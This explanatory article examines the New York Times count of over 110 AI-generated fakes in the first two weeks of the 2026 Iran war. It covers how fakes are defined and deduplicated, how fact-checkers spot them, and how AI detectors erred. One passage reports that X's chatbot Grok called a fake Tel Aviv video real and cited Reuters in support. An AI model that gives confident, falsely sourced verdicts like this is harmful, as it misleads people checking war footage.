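# The New York Times count of AI-generated fakes in the first two weeks of the 2026 Iran war

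## The war, the article and what it claimed

On 13 March 2026, two weeks into the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran, The New York Times published a count of AI fakes about the fighting. An AI fake is an image or video made or altered with generative AI and presented as real. *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (2026), by Stuart A. Thompson and Alexander Cardia, reported over 110 "unique" fakes, meaning distinct images and videos rather than separate posts. Other outlets repeated the number, often alongside a finding from the analytics firm Cyabra that most AI videos of the war favoured Iran. The Times and Cyabra counted different things, but later accounts tend to conflate their findings.

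The war began on 28 February, when American and Israeli air strikes hit targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by attacking Israel and US bases in Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, according to the Reuters summary in Al-Monitor (2026). It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil is shipped. A first ceasefire came on 8 April, and a US-Iranian memorandum to end the war followed on 17 June. The truce collapsed on 8 July, and the conflict was still unresolved in early December. The Times article dates from the start of the war, when governments were still disputing what the first strikes had hit.

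### Few independent pictures

Very few people inside Iran could send pictures out. The government had cut off the internet on 8 January, during mass protests. It loosened the shutdown later that month but kept severe restrictions in place until 26 May. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article on how reporters coped with the shortage of images, Alex Pasternack calls this shutdown the longest near-total communications blackout in history. He adds that governments across the Gulf detained dozens of people in their effort to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. In Israel, reporters had to submit footage of impact sites to a military censor.

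So the shortage had a different cause in each place, which matters because many of the fakes were set in Tel Aviv or at sea. Iran's shutdown did not stop people in Tel Aviv from posting what they saw. A warship at sea has no bystanders, so anyone who wanted to check a picture of a burning aircraft carrier depended on the navy that owned it or on a satellite.

Commercial satellites rarely catch a strike as it happens, but images from before and after show whether a building is still standing. On 2 March, before the Pentagon had given details, CNN used satellite images to show a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had just killed six American service members. Over the following days, several outlets used satellite images to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people. CJR notes that much of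 this material came from a single company, Planet Labs, whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land daily.

On 6 March, Planet began to delay new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours, but at first not those of Iran itself, according to Dawn's *Prominent satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026). Customers normally get the pictures within a few hours, as Arana (2026) reported for the news agency AFP in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*. A few days later Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. The Reuters story in Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) says the company told customers of the change on Monday 9 March, while Arana gives the date as 10 March and CJR as 11 March. Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians. Its competitor Vantor,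 formerly Maxar, also restricted images of the region and denied that any government had told it to.

On 4 April Planet made the hold indefinite and backdated it to 8 or 9 March. This time it named the US government, which had asked all satellite image providers to do the same. Planet reopened its Middle East archive in early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But in November the Times reported on restrictions over wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026).

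Only the first two of these steps, the 96-hour hold and the 14-day hold, fall within the two weeks that the Times counted. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator (someone who checks events from publicly available material), told CJR that independent verification matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still contest what happened. Even the shorter hold lasted longer than that. Jake Godin, who does the same kind of work at the investigative group Bellingcat, was short of both his usual kinds of evidence, The Public's Radio reports, because civilians inside Iran could send out little and the satellite images that might have corroborated their pictures were disappearing.

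The delays in releasing Planet's satellite images probably made fakes harder to refute, but they cannot have set off the first wave. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026), which came out on 9 March, describes a large campaign with AI-made material during the first week of the war, and for most of that week Planet's images were still reaching customers within hours. These dates don't fit very well with The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, which comes close to attributing the fakes to the missing images, with a subheading about AI fakes filling the gap that real footage leaves.

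The shortage gave forgers something new to imitate. The Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian government, published an AI-altered Google Earth picture and claimed it was a satellite image of a destroyed American radar installation in Qatar. The Decoder also relays a warning from the analyst Tal Hagin about social media accounts that pose as open-source investigators and pass off AI-made satellite images as intelligence.

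### The article and its claims

Art of the Prank's *You Say You Want a Revolution* reprints the opening of the Times article, names both authors and gives the date as 13 March 2026. Thompson and Cardia write of items "from the past two weeks about the war in the Middle East" but give no first or last day. If 28 February is day one, 13 March is day fourteen, so the period is effectively the whole war up to publication. The subject is somewhat wider than the headline's "War With Iran" and would include a fake of an American embassy burning in Saudi Arabia as well as a fake of Tehran.

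Times journalists found the items and judged each one to be AI-generated, so the count depends on their judgement. "Over 110" is the number they identified, and it is not worded as an estimate of how many existed.

Thompson and Cardia write that the fakes were "seen millions of times" on networks like X, TikTok and Facebook, and "countless more times" in private messaging apps. A view is one display or play as the platform counts it, so one person can account for several. The first claim deserves more trust because platforms display counters on many public posts, and a reporter can add those up. No outsider can see how often a clip plays in private chats, so "countless" is literally true, but the idea that the number is large rests on the reporters' sense of how people in the region share things.

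The finding that most AI videos of the war pushed pro-Iranian views comes from Cyabra, not the Times, and describes the material Cyabra collected. The Times's 110 items may well lean the same way, but that is an inference from Cyabra's collection.

Marc Owen Jones, a media researcher at Northwestern University, judged that there was more AI content around than ever before. The count cannot confirm his impression, because it covers only two weeks of one war and includes no earlier period for comparison. Jones also thought the fakes were meant to exaggerate Iran's military strength and to make the war look far more devastating for America's allies than it was.

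According to the headline, the fakes "cause chaos", and Thompson and Cardia write that the videos added a "chaotic and confusing layer" to the conflict online. This may well be right, but neither the number of fakes nor the number of views measures confusion. Somebody would have to ask viewers to find out how many believed a clip or gave up on believing anything.

The Decoder gets the count right but blurs these claims. It says the fakes "reached an audience of millions", which treats views as people. It applies Cyabra's majority finding to "these AI fakes", as though the firm had sorted the Times's collection. Its introduction also suggests that Iran appears to be deploying the forgeries as a deliberate weapon, but the fact that a fake makes one side look good does not establish who made or directed it.

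The distinction mattered politically at the time. President Trump was accusing Iran of using AI as a "disinformation weapon" and, without providing evidence, accusing Western media of coordinating closely with Tehran. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war.

### What the fakes showed

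Thompson and Cardia reported that the fakes covered every aspect of the fighting. Some showed Israelis screaming and cowering as explosions hit Tel Aviv. Others showed missiles and torpedoes striking American warships, Iranians mourning their dead, or invented soldiers protesting against the war. The article displayed dozens of examples.

CNN's fact-checker had described a similar range of fakes two days earlier. *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* (Dale, 2026) lists fakes showing a barrage of missiles falling on Tel Aviv, a panicked crowd at an airport there, captured US special forces held at gunpoint by Iranians, a convoy of American troops in Iran, and a downed American plane being paraded through Tehran. The still images included a burning US base in Iraq and Khamenei's body under rubble.

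Some of these scenes showed events that never happened, while others resembled real ones. Iran did fire missiles at Israel, Khamenei was dead, and Iranians had people to mourn. A fake image of such an event shows a scene that no camera recorded, but a viewer who knows the event took place has less reason to doubt the image.

After Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had attacked the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, AI-generated images of the ship in flames spread across social media. The United States replied that the attack had failed and the ship was undamaged. The images illustrated the Guards' claim without adding any evidence for it, and hardly anyone outside the two militaries could check whether it was true.

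According to The Decoder, the Times also noted that real combat footage from this war was mostly distant and shot at night, while the fakes looked more like Hollywood action films, with mushroom clouds and glowing hypersonic missiles. This is probably because people who film real strikes are usually far away and don't know where the missile will land, so they capture a flash on the horizon. Someone generating a video can choose a close, well-lit view. The difference is only a tendency among the fakes that the reporters caught, and a forger could also generate a dull, dark, shaky clip.

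### How a typed sentence becomes a video

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from a very large number of examples and uses them to produce new ones. To train a common type of image generator, engineers add random noise to real pictures that come with descriptions, and the program learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. The trained program can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by a typed description, until it has produced a new picture. A text-to-video tool does this for a sequence of frames, and has to keep the buildings, smoke and people consistent from one frame to the next.

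The user does not need to know any of this. They type a sentence about missiles over a city, wait, and try again if the result looks wrong. The company behind the tool has already paid for the expensive part, which is training the program.

Deceiving people about wars was already easy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Dale recalls, social media filled with crude photoshopped images and mislabelled clips from video games, films and past events. Putting a false caption on an old video takes almost no effort, but the forger has to find footage that roughly fits the story, and a sceptic may find the same footage with its original date. A generated clip can fit the story exactly, down to the skyline, and has no older original for a sceptic to find.

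AI-generated fakes had already appeared during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. A specialist interviewed by TechTarget about that war said that much of the fake content came from Veo 3, Google's video generator, and that everyone now had access to tools for making "hyper-realistic fakes of anything you can imagine". Many of these tools were free. In March 2026, Shayan Sardarizadeh, who debunks war footage for BBC Verify, told Dale that this wider access was the main change of the past year or so, and that untrained viewers could hardly tell the fakes from real video.

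## What counts as one AI fake

Thompson and Cardia counted 110 "unique A.I.-generated images and videos" about the war, which they also call fakes. A count like this requires reporters to decide whether each clip belongs in the category and whether it is new or a copy of one already on the list. Their examples are invented scenes, so they evidently meant pictures that a viewer might take for a record of real events. It is unclear from their wording whether a real photograph run through an AI tool counts as "A.I.-generated", or how much two clips have to differ for both to be "unique".

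A real photograph altered with AI can count as an AI fake if the definition requires only that AI changed the picture and that someone presents it as real. A stricter definition would count only pictures made entirely by AI. A looser one would drop the requirement that someone presents the result as real, and would include everything about the war that AI helped to make, even jokes.

Some items are fakes under all of these definitions. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, tracked a video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv with the sound of explosions. AI generated the whole scene, and people posted it as footage of the war.

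### Real photographs that AI has changed

One widely shared picture, sharp and dramatic, shows an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man moments after parachuting from his jet. Some media outlets published it, although the pilot appears to have four fingers on each hand. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026), in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, reported that AFP's fact-checkers had found SynthID in it, the invisible watermark that Google's AI tools leave in their output. They also found an earlier version on Telegram that was blurry but otherwise identical, and verification tools classified it as real. A video of the same scene had been circulating since 2 March, satellite images confirmed the location, and Kuwait had shot down three American warplanes by mistake. Somebody probably used an AI tool to sharpen a poor photo, and the tool invented details that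 the camera had missed, including the fingers.

The fact-checking site Snopes calls the sharp picture a fake. Christensen (2026), in *Fake image of man in Kuwait confronting crashed US fighter pilot*, gives the site's rule that such images are fake "even if they are based on authentic images". AFP classed the sharp picture separately, as an "enhanced" image of a situation that appears to be genuine. Christensen was more cautious than AFP about the blurry photo and the video, and could not independently verify either.

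If AFP is right about the original, the photo of the pilot is an AI fake on the loose definition but not on the strict one. It also meets the definition in between, because AI altered the photo and people passed it off as an ordinary one, though it is odd to call a picture of a real event a fake. The argument for counting it is that invented details can change what a picture seems to prove. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick give the example of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents shot in Minneapolis in January 2026. Someone used AI to enhance a grainy frame from a real video of the shooting, and some users thought they saw a weapon in Pretti's hand, when the object was a phone. The argument against counting the pilot photo is that the total would then combine a sharpened photo of a real event with pictures of battles that never happened, and a reader who hears "110 fakes" will mostly imagine the battles.

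A picture of a huge blaze near Erbil airport in northern Iraq is further from the truth. Here too Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick describe a real original, which shows the scene before AI greatly enlarged the fire and smoke column and brightened the colours. A photo caption in Copeland's *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech* gives much the same history for a picture of an explosion at a US base in Iraq. In *AI-Generated Images Falsely Linked To US-Israel-Iran Conflict*, written for the Indian fact-checker BOOM, Alphonso (2026) examined a picture of an explosion at the American base in Erbil. Detection tools indicated that it was made with AI, and Alphonso called it "fake and AI-generated" without mentioning any original.

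These are very likely all the same picture. If so, its classification under the strict definition depends on whether the checker happened to find the original photograph. A positive watermark result doesn't settle this, because it means only that Google's AI made all or part of the image. A newsroom could hardly apply the strict definition consistently to so many clips, so the Times's 110 probably includes at least a few altered photographs rather than only fully generated images.

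### One satellite picture, two countries

BBC Verify and Dale write that the Tehran Times satellite picture was supposed to show damage to an American base in Bahrain, but an AFP story in the Taipei Times (2026) places the claimed damage in Qatar.

According to DW's *Fact check* (2026), a newspaper posted a pair of images on X, supposedly showing "An American radar in Qatar" before and after an Iranian drone strike. The "before" image is genuine, but it shows the US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, and matches a Google Earth capture from 10 February 2025. The "after" image is an AI version of the same view with destruction added, and the vehicles are still parked exactly where they were a year earlier. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) found social media users claiming that the same pair showed Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar.

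A separate fake of the Qatar radar circulated at the same time. On 28 February the Tehran Times reported the Revolutionary Guards' claim to have destroyed the radar in a text-only post. On 3 March a different account posted an image of what looked like the wreck. Sarah Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, compared it with satellite images for the debunking site Lead Stories. The fake radar has one visible eight-sided antenna array, while the real one has three circular arrays and is part of a much larger building. Thompson shows that the image is false but doesn't attribute it to AI, so it may not belong in a count of AI fakes. Anyone compiling a list from press reports could easily count the Tehran Times picture twice, once under each country, or count it and this image as one fake.

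Iran did hit the Bahrain base, and BBC Verify confirmed several videos of the strikes from the first day of the war. The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) quotes Jeremy Binnie of the defence intelligence company Janes as saying that an AI mock-up of damage to the naval base turned out to show "pretty much exactly what happened". If Binnie means the Tehran Times picture, he overstates its accuracy. Summers compared it with genuine before-and-after images that the Times had published, and the details of the damage differ. Whoever made the fake had no way of recording the damage and could only guess at it.

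The AI image also has extra buildings at the top and bottom of the frame, and DW noticed that existing ones had changed shape. This suggests that the tool redrew the entire view instead of adding rubble to a photograph. It is then unclear whether the image meets the strict definition, since every pixel may be new while the layout is copied from something real. Under the other two definitions, the pair contains one AI fake and one genuine image, both with a false location.

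### Cartoons, jokes and film clips

Some AI videos about the war are obviously not news footage. On 7 March, during the two weeks the Times covered, the Tehran-based outlet Explosive Media began publishing English-language AI videos with Lego-style characters, according to RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, a Canadian government analysis of foreign information operations. In one clip described in NDTV's *As Iran's Lego-Style Videos Go Viral, Meet The Team Behind Them*, a Lego Donald Trump launches a missile that strikes an Iranian school. The team combines AI with digital editing and takes about 24 hours to make a two-minute clip.

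The Lego-style videos are war propaganda made with the help of AI, but their makers present them as cartoons. They count as fakes only under the loose definition, and the Times's reference to scenes "falsely depicted" suggests that its reporters left them out. Including them would not have changed the total much. At a clip a day, the team behind them could have finished about seven between 7 and 13 March, although RRM Canada has also found a growing number of imitators. A count of views would change much more, because the videos drew tens of millions of views during March.

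Other jokes look like photographs. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) covers a realistic portrait of an Israeli pilot named Halach Boome, whom posts credited with killing Khamenei. The name is a pun on a Hebrew phrase that means roughly "went boom". Hebrew speakers may get the joke at once, but other readers see a photo of a pilot. Whether an image is "presented as real" therefore depends on both the post and its readers. It is probably sensible to count an image once some post has presented it seriously to people who could believe it. The pilot would then be an AI fake under both the strict and the loose definition.

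A fake should count whether or not it is convincing. The National calls a video of an inflating dummy tank "a fairly obvious" AI fake, but it counts because people posted it as evidence that Iran was using decoys.

The White House clips instead combine scenes from films and games with footage of strikes. One that Good Morning America described shows superhero films, anime, *Top Gun* and *Braveheart*, then video of strikes on Iran, and ends with the words "flawless victory" from the game *Mortal Kombat*. Another goes from a scene in *Grand Theft Auto* to real footage of an American strike on what appears to be a box truck. When the strike lands, the word "wasted" appears on screen, as it does in the game. The Irish Times' *Call of Duty and Top Gun memes* (2026) reports that the White House and the Pentagon released such videos on X, TikTok and Instagram, and that critics objected to the "gamification"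 of a war.

*GT investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls the White House videos "AI-generated". But combining film and game clips with footage of real strikes takes only ordinary editing software, and viewers are meant to recognise the films and games. So the videos are not AI fakes under the strict definition. Under the loose one, they would count only if AI had made or altered some part of them, and the use of film and game footage does not show that it did. People can reasonably find the videos offensive, or misleading about what war is like, even if they are not fakes.

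### Fakes with no AI in them

Miscaptioned footage is real or video-game footage that someone presents as showing a different event. It falls outside even the loose definition. Summers cites a video of a burning building that the commentator Maram Susli posted as the "CIA headquarters in Dubai", which actually showed a 2015 residential fire in the neighbouring city of Sharjah. Another user presented footage of the 2025 funeral of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah as Khamenei's. PolitiFact traced footage of a supposed explosion in the Iran war to a 2015 explosion at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China. TechBriefly's *BBC Verify* (2026) recounts that the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, reposted a clip from the game *War Thunder* as real combat and later deleted it.

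The same false claim can also circulate with both an AI fake and a real image. BBC Verify found an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper in flames, with a crowd running towards it. Summers found a post making the same claim with a real photo from 2015, in which what looks like smoke is fog. Only the video is an AI fake. Brady Africk, who investigates doctored satellite images, told AFP that people appear to have made some of them by hand, by adding marks of damage to a genuine picture. The Times's count of 110 therefore covers only one kind of visual deception, and the total number of false pictures of the war was larger.

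### When two clips are the same fake

BBC Verify found the Tel Aviv video in more than 300 posts, but a count of unique items would include it only once. Deciding which items are distinct is hard because people change fakes as they share them.

Platforms usually compress a video again when someone uploads it, so two copies that look identical often differ as files. A program that compared them byte by byte would count many reposts as new videos. Software for finding near-duplicates compares the rough pattern of light and dark instead, though some versions can miss a mirrored copy. A reporter who puts the two clips side by side can quickly see that one is a flipped or cropped version of the other. Cropped, mirrored and shortened copies show nothing that the original didn't, so there is little reason to count them separately.

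A new soundtrack is less clear-cut. Suppose someone dubs the Tel Aviv video with commentary that places the strike in Haifa. This adds a false claim but no new footage, so the Times's count of images and videos should probably not go up, whereas a count of false claims should.

Unlike copies, clips generated from the same prompt count as separate items. The generator starts from different noise each time, so the same prompt normally produces different buildings and explosions. Outsiders also rarely know that two clips share a prompt, and can judge only what they see. In the June 2025 war, AAP FactCheck's *Social media bombarded by fake AI videos of Israel-Iran conflict* identified several versions of fake damage to Ben Gurion airport. Those are several unique items about one invented event, regardless of how many people made them.

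The Times put images and videos into one total. Such a count can include the same fake twice if someone saves a frame from a fake video and it circulates as a photograph. A reporter who has seen only the still has no reason to merge it with the video.

A compilation can be counted as one video or as separate clips. Dale describes a video presented as security-camera footage of Iranian military sites blowing up. Three of its four clips appear to be AI-made, and the fourth is real but a year old. The video counts as one AI fake if it is left whole, or as three AI fakes and one piece of miscaptioned footage if it is split. If one of the AI clips had already circulated on its own, splitting the compilation would add only two new fakes.

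Adding up published fact-checks would count some items more than once. SeeCheck's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* names six other organisations that had each published a debunking of the same image, which appears to show a strike on the painted outline of an aircraft.

### Twenty invented posts

In this hypothetical example, twenty posts all carry AI fakes, and only the rule for counting them changes. Under "versions", every visible or audible change counts as a new item. Under "originals", all copies of the same generated image or video, including stills, count as one item. Under "events", everything that shows the same invented event counts as one item.

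| What the posts carry | Posts | Versions | Originals | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A video of a burning harbour: six plain copies, two identical mirrored copies, one cropped copy, one still | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A second video of the same harbour fire, from the same prompt: four plain copies, one with a new voice-over | 5 | 2 | 1 | already counted |
| A picture of a sinking tanker: five plain copies | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
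| Total | 20 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The same posts contain seven, three or two fakes, depending on the counting rule. The Times's word "unique" rules out 20. "Unique" fits "originals" best, since most people would call a mirrored video the same video, but reporters compiling a list quickly could easily include a still or a re-voiced copy as a separate fake.

### What would move the 110

The Times's total would be higher if it counted altered copies and stills as separate items, split compilations, or included cartoons. It would be lower if it merged clips of the same invented event or required AI to have made the whole picture. That requirement would remove the Erbil blaze and perhaps the Tehran Times image, if they are on the list. How much the total would change depends on what is on the list. The rule for copies may well matter more than the definition of a fake, because a popular clip can have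 many versions, while each disputed photograph changes the total by only one.

The Times count of 110 shouldn't be compared with totals in other units. Cyabra reported "37K+ pieces of AI-generated or manipulated narratives" from the first week of the war. It counted posts and other pieces of content, so the Tel Aviv video alone could account for hundreds, and "manipulated" may include material that involves no AI. The ratio of about 340 to 1 between the two totals therefore doesn't show what share of the fakes the Times found. The Times could have missed most of the material Cyabra counted, or the two teams could have been looking at much the same material, since 110 fakes with 300 posts each would come to 33,000 posts. The 300 is an illustration and not an estimate, because few fakes can have spread as widely as the Tel Aviv video.

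## How the Times told fakes from real footage

The Times had to judge whether AI had made each clip before including it in the count of 110. A summary of the article by the Spanish-language station Zol FM lists buildings that don't exist, illegible text and strange movements as some of the signs. Journalists checking pictures of this war could also use invisible watermarks and AI detectors. Neither the opening of Thompson and Cardia's article nor Zol FM's summary gives a rule for how many of these tests an item had to fail.

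The Times's rule for identifying fakes matters because some tests go wrong far more often than others. The list probably includes some real footage if a detector's result was enough, but very little if reporters also required a visible error or a traceable source. In January 2026, after the United States abducted the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, the paper's Visual Investigations team searched unverified images of him for inconsistencies such as odd-looking aircraft windows, according to the news site Briefly. The Verge's *How the experts figure out what's real in the age of deepfakes*, which quotes a Times spokesperson on the paper's checks, notes a lack of reliable detection tools. So the reporters probably didn't leave the decision to software, but that is a guess based on the paper's habits.

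### Errors that a viewer can see

AI video generators produce typical city streets without matching them to a map. A generated video of missiles over Tel Aviv shows a plausible Mediterranean city with some buildings that don't exist, so a reporter can compare the skyline with photographs. In *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, a PolitiFact guide, Tuquero (2026) recommends checking street and shop signs by looking the place up on Google Maps.

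Lettering is hard for generators because anyone who knows the language will notice a malformed letter, while a tree with a misplaced branch still looks like a tree. Movement goes wrong when the program fails to keep an object consistent between frames. Sarah Thompson (2026), in *Video Purportedly Showing Iranian Missiles Striking Israel At Night Is AI Generated*, describes a clip in which a building in the corner seems to crumble on its own, while the buildings on either side of the explosions shift up and down relative to each other.

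If a video captioned as Tel Aviv shows a building that doesn't exist there, the caption is wrong, but the video could still be real footage of another city or a clip from a video game. Buildings that slide past each other are much stronger evidence that a video is AI-generated. Tuquero adds some weaker clues, such as a suspiciously quiet background or a length of eight seconds or less. Some generators produce at most eight seconds at once, but many people also film clips that short on their phones.

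Real scenes can contain apparent errors too. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced in Gaza, was raising money online for food when accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) point out in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that mass-produced textiles often carry misspelled English as decoration.

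A clip with no visible errors may still be AI-generated. Extra fingers used to give AI images away, but newer tools rarely make that mistake. Tal Hagin, the analyst who warned about fake investigators, told Tuquero that even seasoned experts now find fakes harder to identify.

### The deck of the USS Abraham Lincoln

One X post about the supposed sinking of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln had 8 million views by midday on 2 March. That day Tuquero (2026), in *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln*, compared the deck in one of the videos with Associated Press photographs of the ship from 2019 and January 2026. The real carrier has empty space on both sides of the painted runway lines, but the ship in the video has none on one side. The ship's edge is clean there, which suggests that a missile did not tear the missing strip away. The planes in the water also have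 unrealistic shapes.

The comparison is good evidence because it shows that the ship is not the Lincoln without requiring anyone to trust the US Navy. It doesn't show that AI made the video, since a game designer could also get the deck wrong. The misshapen planes suggest AI but don't prove it. Tuquero's fact-check never mentions AI, and only the guide ten days later puts the clip among AI-made images. A second video in the same fact-check was miscaptioned footage, online since June 2025 and possibly from a game.

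Fact-checkers also looked for other evidence that a real event would have left. Malashenko (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Iranian Missile Striking Or Sinking U.S.S. 'Abraham Lincoln'*, found no other angles or sharper copies of a clip said to show the ship sinking, and no credible news report of it. Robert Farley, who teaches national security at the University of Kentucky, told PolitiFact that people on board and on neighbouring ships would have seen such an attack. This check can expose a false story even when the picture is flawless, but it works poorly for small events with few witnesses.

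### What a watermark proves

Google's tools add SynthID to a picture by changing its pixels very slightly, in a pattern that the eye can't see but a matching program can look for. This makes it harder to remove than a logo in the corner. Anyone can upload an image to Google's chatbot Gemini and ask whether it contains SynthID. Some fakes could be identified without this check. Tuquero found images of American soldiers supposedly captured by Iran that still had the visible Gemini logo in the bottom right corner.

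A positive result is strong evidence that Google's AI handled a picture, but it doesn't show that the event was invented, as with the sharpened photo of the pilot in Kuwait. Someone could also try to discredit a real photo by running it through a Google tool, posting the result and waiting for others to find the watermark. Alimardani and Rigot describe a similar case from April 2024, in which unknown people used AI to give an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza a third leg. The doctored photo then circulated as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated.

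The absence of a SynthID watermark is weak evidence that footage is real, because generators from companies other than Google may not add one and heavy editing can damage it. Visible watermarks are even less reliable because, as PBS notes, people can often remove them easily.

### The Tel Aviv missile video

AI detectors can flag a fake even if the generator left no mark on it. Developers train them on many real and AI-made pictures to tell the two apart by statistical traces, such as the texture of the noise. The detector then scores how likely each new picture is to be AI-made. When AFP examined a viral clip of Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv, Hive's detector put the likelihood of AI at 99%. AFP also pointed to visual artifacts, according to Particle.news' *State-Linked AI War Fakes Flood Social Media*.

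Other fact-checkers found such artifacts in Tel Aviv videos that may well be the same clip. BOOM noticed that cars along the road and solar panels on the roofs were distorted, and Hive's detection tool rated the video 99.3% likely to be AI-generated. The Times of India had reported that video as real. Euronews (2026) found duplicated rooftops, unnaturally orange smoke and no sound of sirens.

In *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026*, Malashenko (2026) traced one video, which spread on X on 3 March, to an account that had labelled it as AI-generated. SeeCheck's *AI Videos and Images Do Not Show Real Scenes From the War* identifies the account as a Facebook page named "Vids Booster", which had posted the video the day before. The original poster's disclosure is better evidence than any score. It also means that the clip became a fake only when others reposted it without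 the label.

Many people who doubted the Tel Aviv footage asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, and it answered that the clip AFP had examined was real. Euronews quotes an exchange in which Grok called the Tel Aviv video "a real photo" and wrongly cited Reuters in support. A chatbot generates a likely answer from its training data and what it finds online. In the first hours of a war, the online material can consist largely of posts repeating the false claim. The News reports that AFP found Grok had also identified numerous other AI visuals of the war as real.

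DW found that Grok also made the opposite mistake, linking real footage of the school that American strikes had hit in Minab, in southern Iran, to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. A NewsGuard editor quoted by iAfrica said X doesn't claim that Grok can reliably detect AI material. Gemini is useful for finding SynthID because it can run a dedicated check for the watermark, but its answer to whether a photo looks fake is only an opinion.

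### Five detectors and fifteen real photographs

In late April and early May 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how often AI image detectors get real war pictures wrong. For *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) took 15 authentic images related to the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, The Guardian and Google Earth. They used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make two altered versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred unneeded background. The heavy edit changed the image's meaning, for instance by adding a missile strike to a picture of a ship. They ran all 45 images through five detectors and counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI".

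| Detector | Real photos flagged as AI (of 15) | Light edits flagged (of 15) | Heavy edits flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Hive's last figure is uncertain because Blachez and colleagues give both "nine" images and a rate of 73.33%, which would be 11. Either way, the two detectors that cleared every real photo also missed the most heavy edits. A developer can set a detector to flag fewer images, which clears more real photos but also misses more altered ones. AI or Not wrongly flagged only one real photo and missed no heavy edits, though it also flagged nearly all the light edits.

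Whether flagging a light edit is a mistake depends on the definition of a fake. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that its software will flag even a real image with an AI filter, while Sightengine's founder said its basic model is meant for images that are fully AI-generated or heavily edited. At least one detector disagreed with the others in 35 of the 45 cases, partly because the companies are trying to detect different things.

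The test used 30 altered versions of real images and none that AI had made from scratch, whereas the examples in the Times article were mostly invented scenes. A detector that misses a missile added to a real photo might still catch a fully AI-generated explosion over Tel Aviv. We can therefore learn a good deal from the results about the danger to real photographs, but much less about how many of the Times's fakes a detector would have found. The test also didn't cover video.

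Hive and Sightengine classified all 15 real photos correctly, but with so small a sample, either one's true error rate on such photos could be as high as about 18% by the usual 95% standard. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of real photos would still get all 15 right about 5% of the time (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). AI or Not made one error, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ScamAI made six, which is harder to explain that way.

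Even this assumes that the 15 photos resemble the ones people argue about online, and they probably don't. NewsGuard took its photos from professional sources, while pictures on social media have often been compressed several times. The head of ZeroGPT told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can all make the software flag a real image, and that news photos from conflict zones often have several of these qualities.

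### A prime minister in a café

Hive made its best-known mistake of the war on a video. After Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave an address on 12 March, social media users shared a blurry frame in which he seemed to have six fingers, and concluded that AI had made the video and that he was dead. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) explains that the extra finger was the bulge of his palm. On 15 March, Netanyahu responded with a clip of himself ordering coffee at a café in the Jerusalem hills and showing five fingers to the camera.

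Hive's detector gave the café clip a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, and users posted the result as proof of Netanyahu's death. *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Tasnim, a news agency run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published another detector result that indicated the clip was fake. Grok also cited "static coffee levels" as a sign of a deepfake.

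The clip was real. The café posted its own photos and videos of the visit, and Reuters matched the clip's background to stock footage of the café. BOOM also sent the clip to the human rights organisation WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams of experts. The teams ran it through several kinds of detection software, including tools that analyse lip movement and facial behaviour, and none found significant evidence of AI manipulation.

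Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit had blurred the background and caused Hive's error, while the WITNESS experts attribute the blur to a phone's portrait mode. Both explanations fit NewsGuard's later test, in which testers lightly edited 15 photos by asking an AI tool to blur the backgrounds, and Hive flagged four of them. Hagin gave Nilsson-Julien a more general explanation, that detectors look for anything statistically unusual and people sometimes hold their hands in unusual ways.

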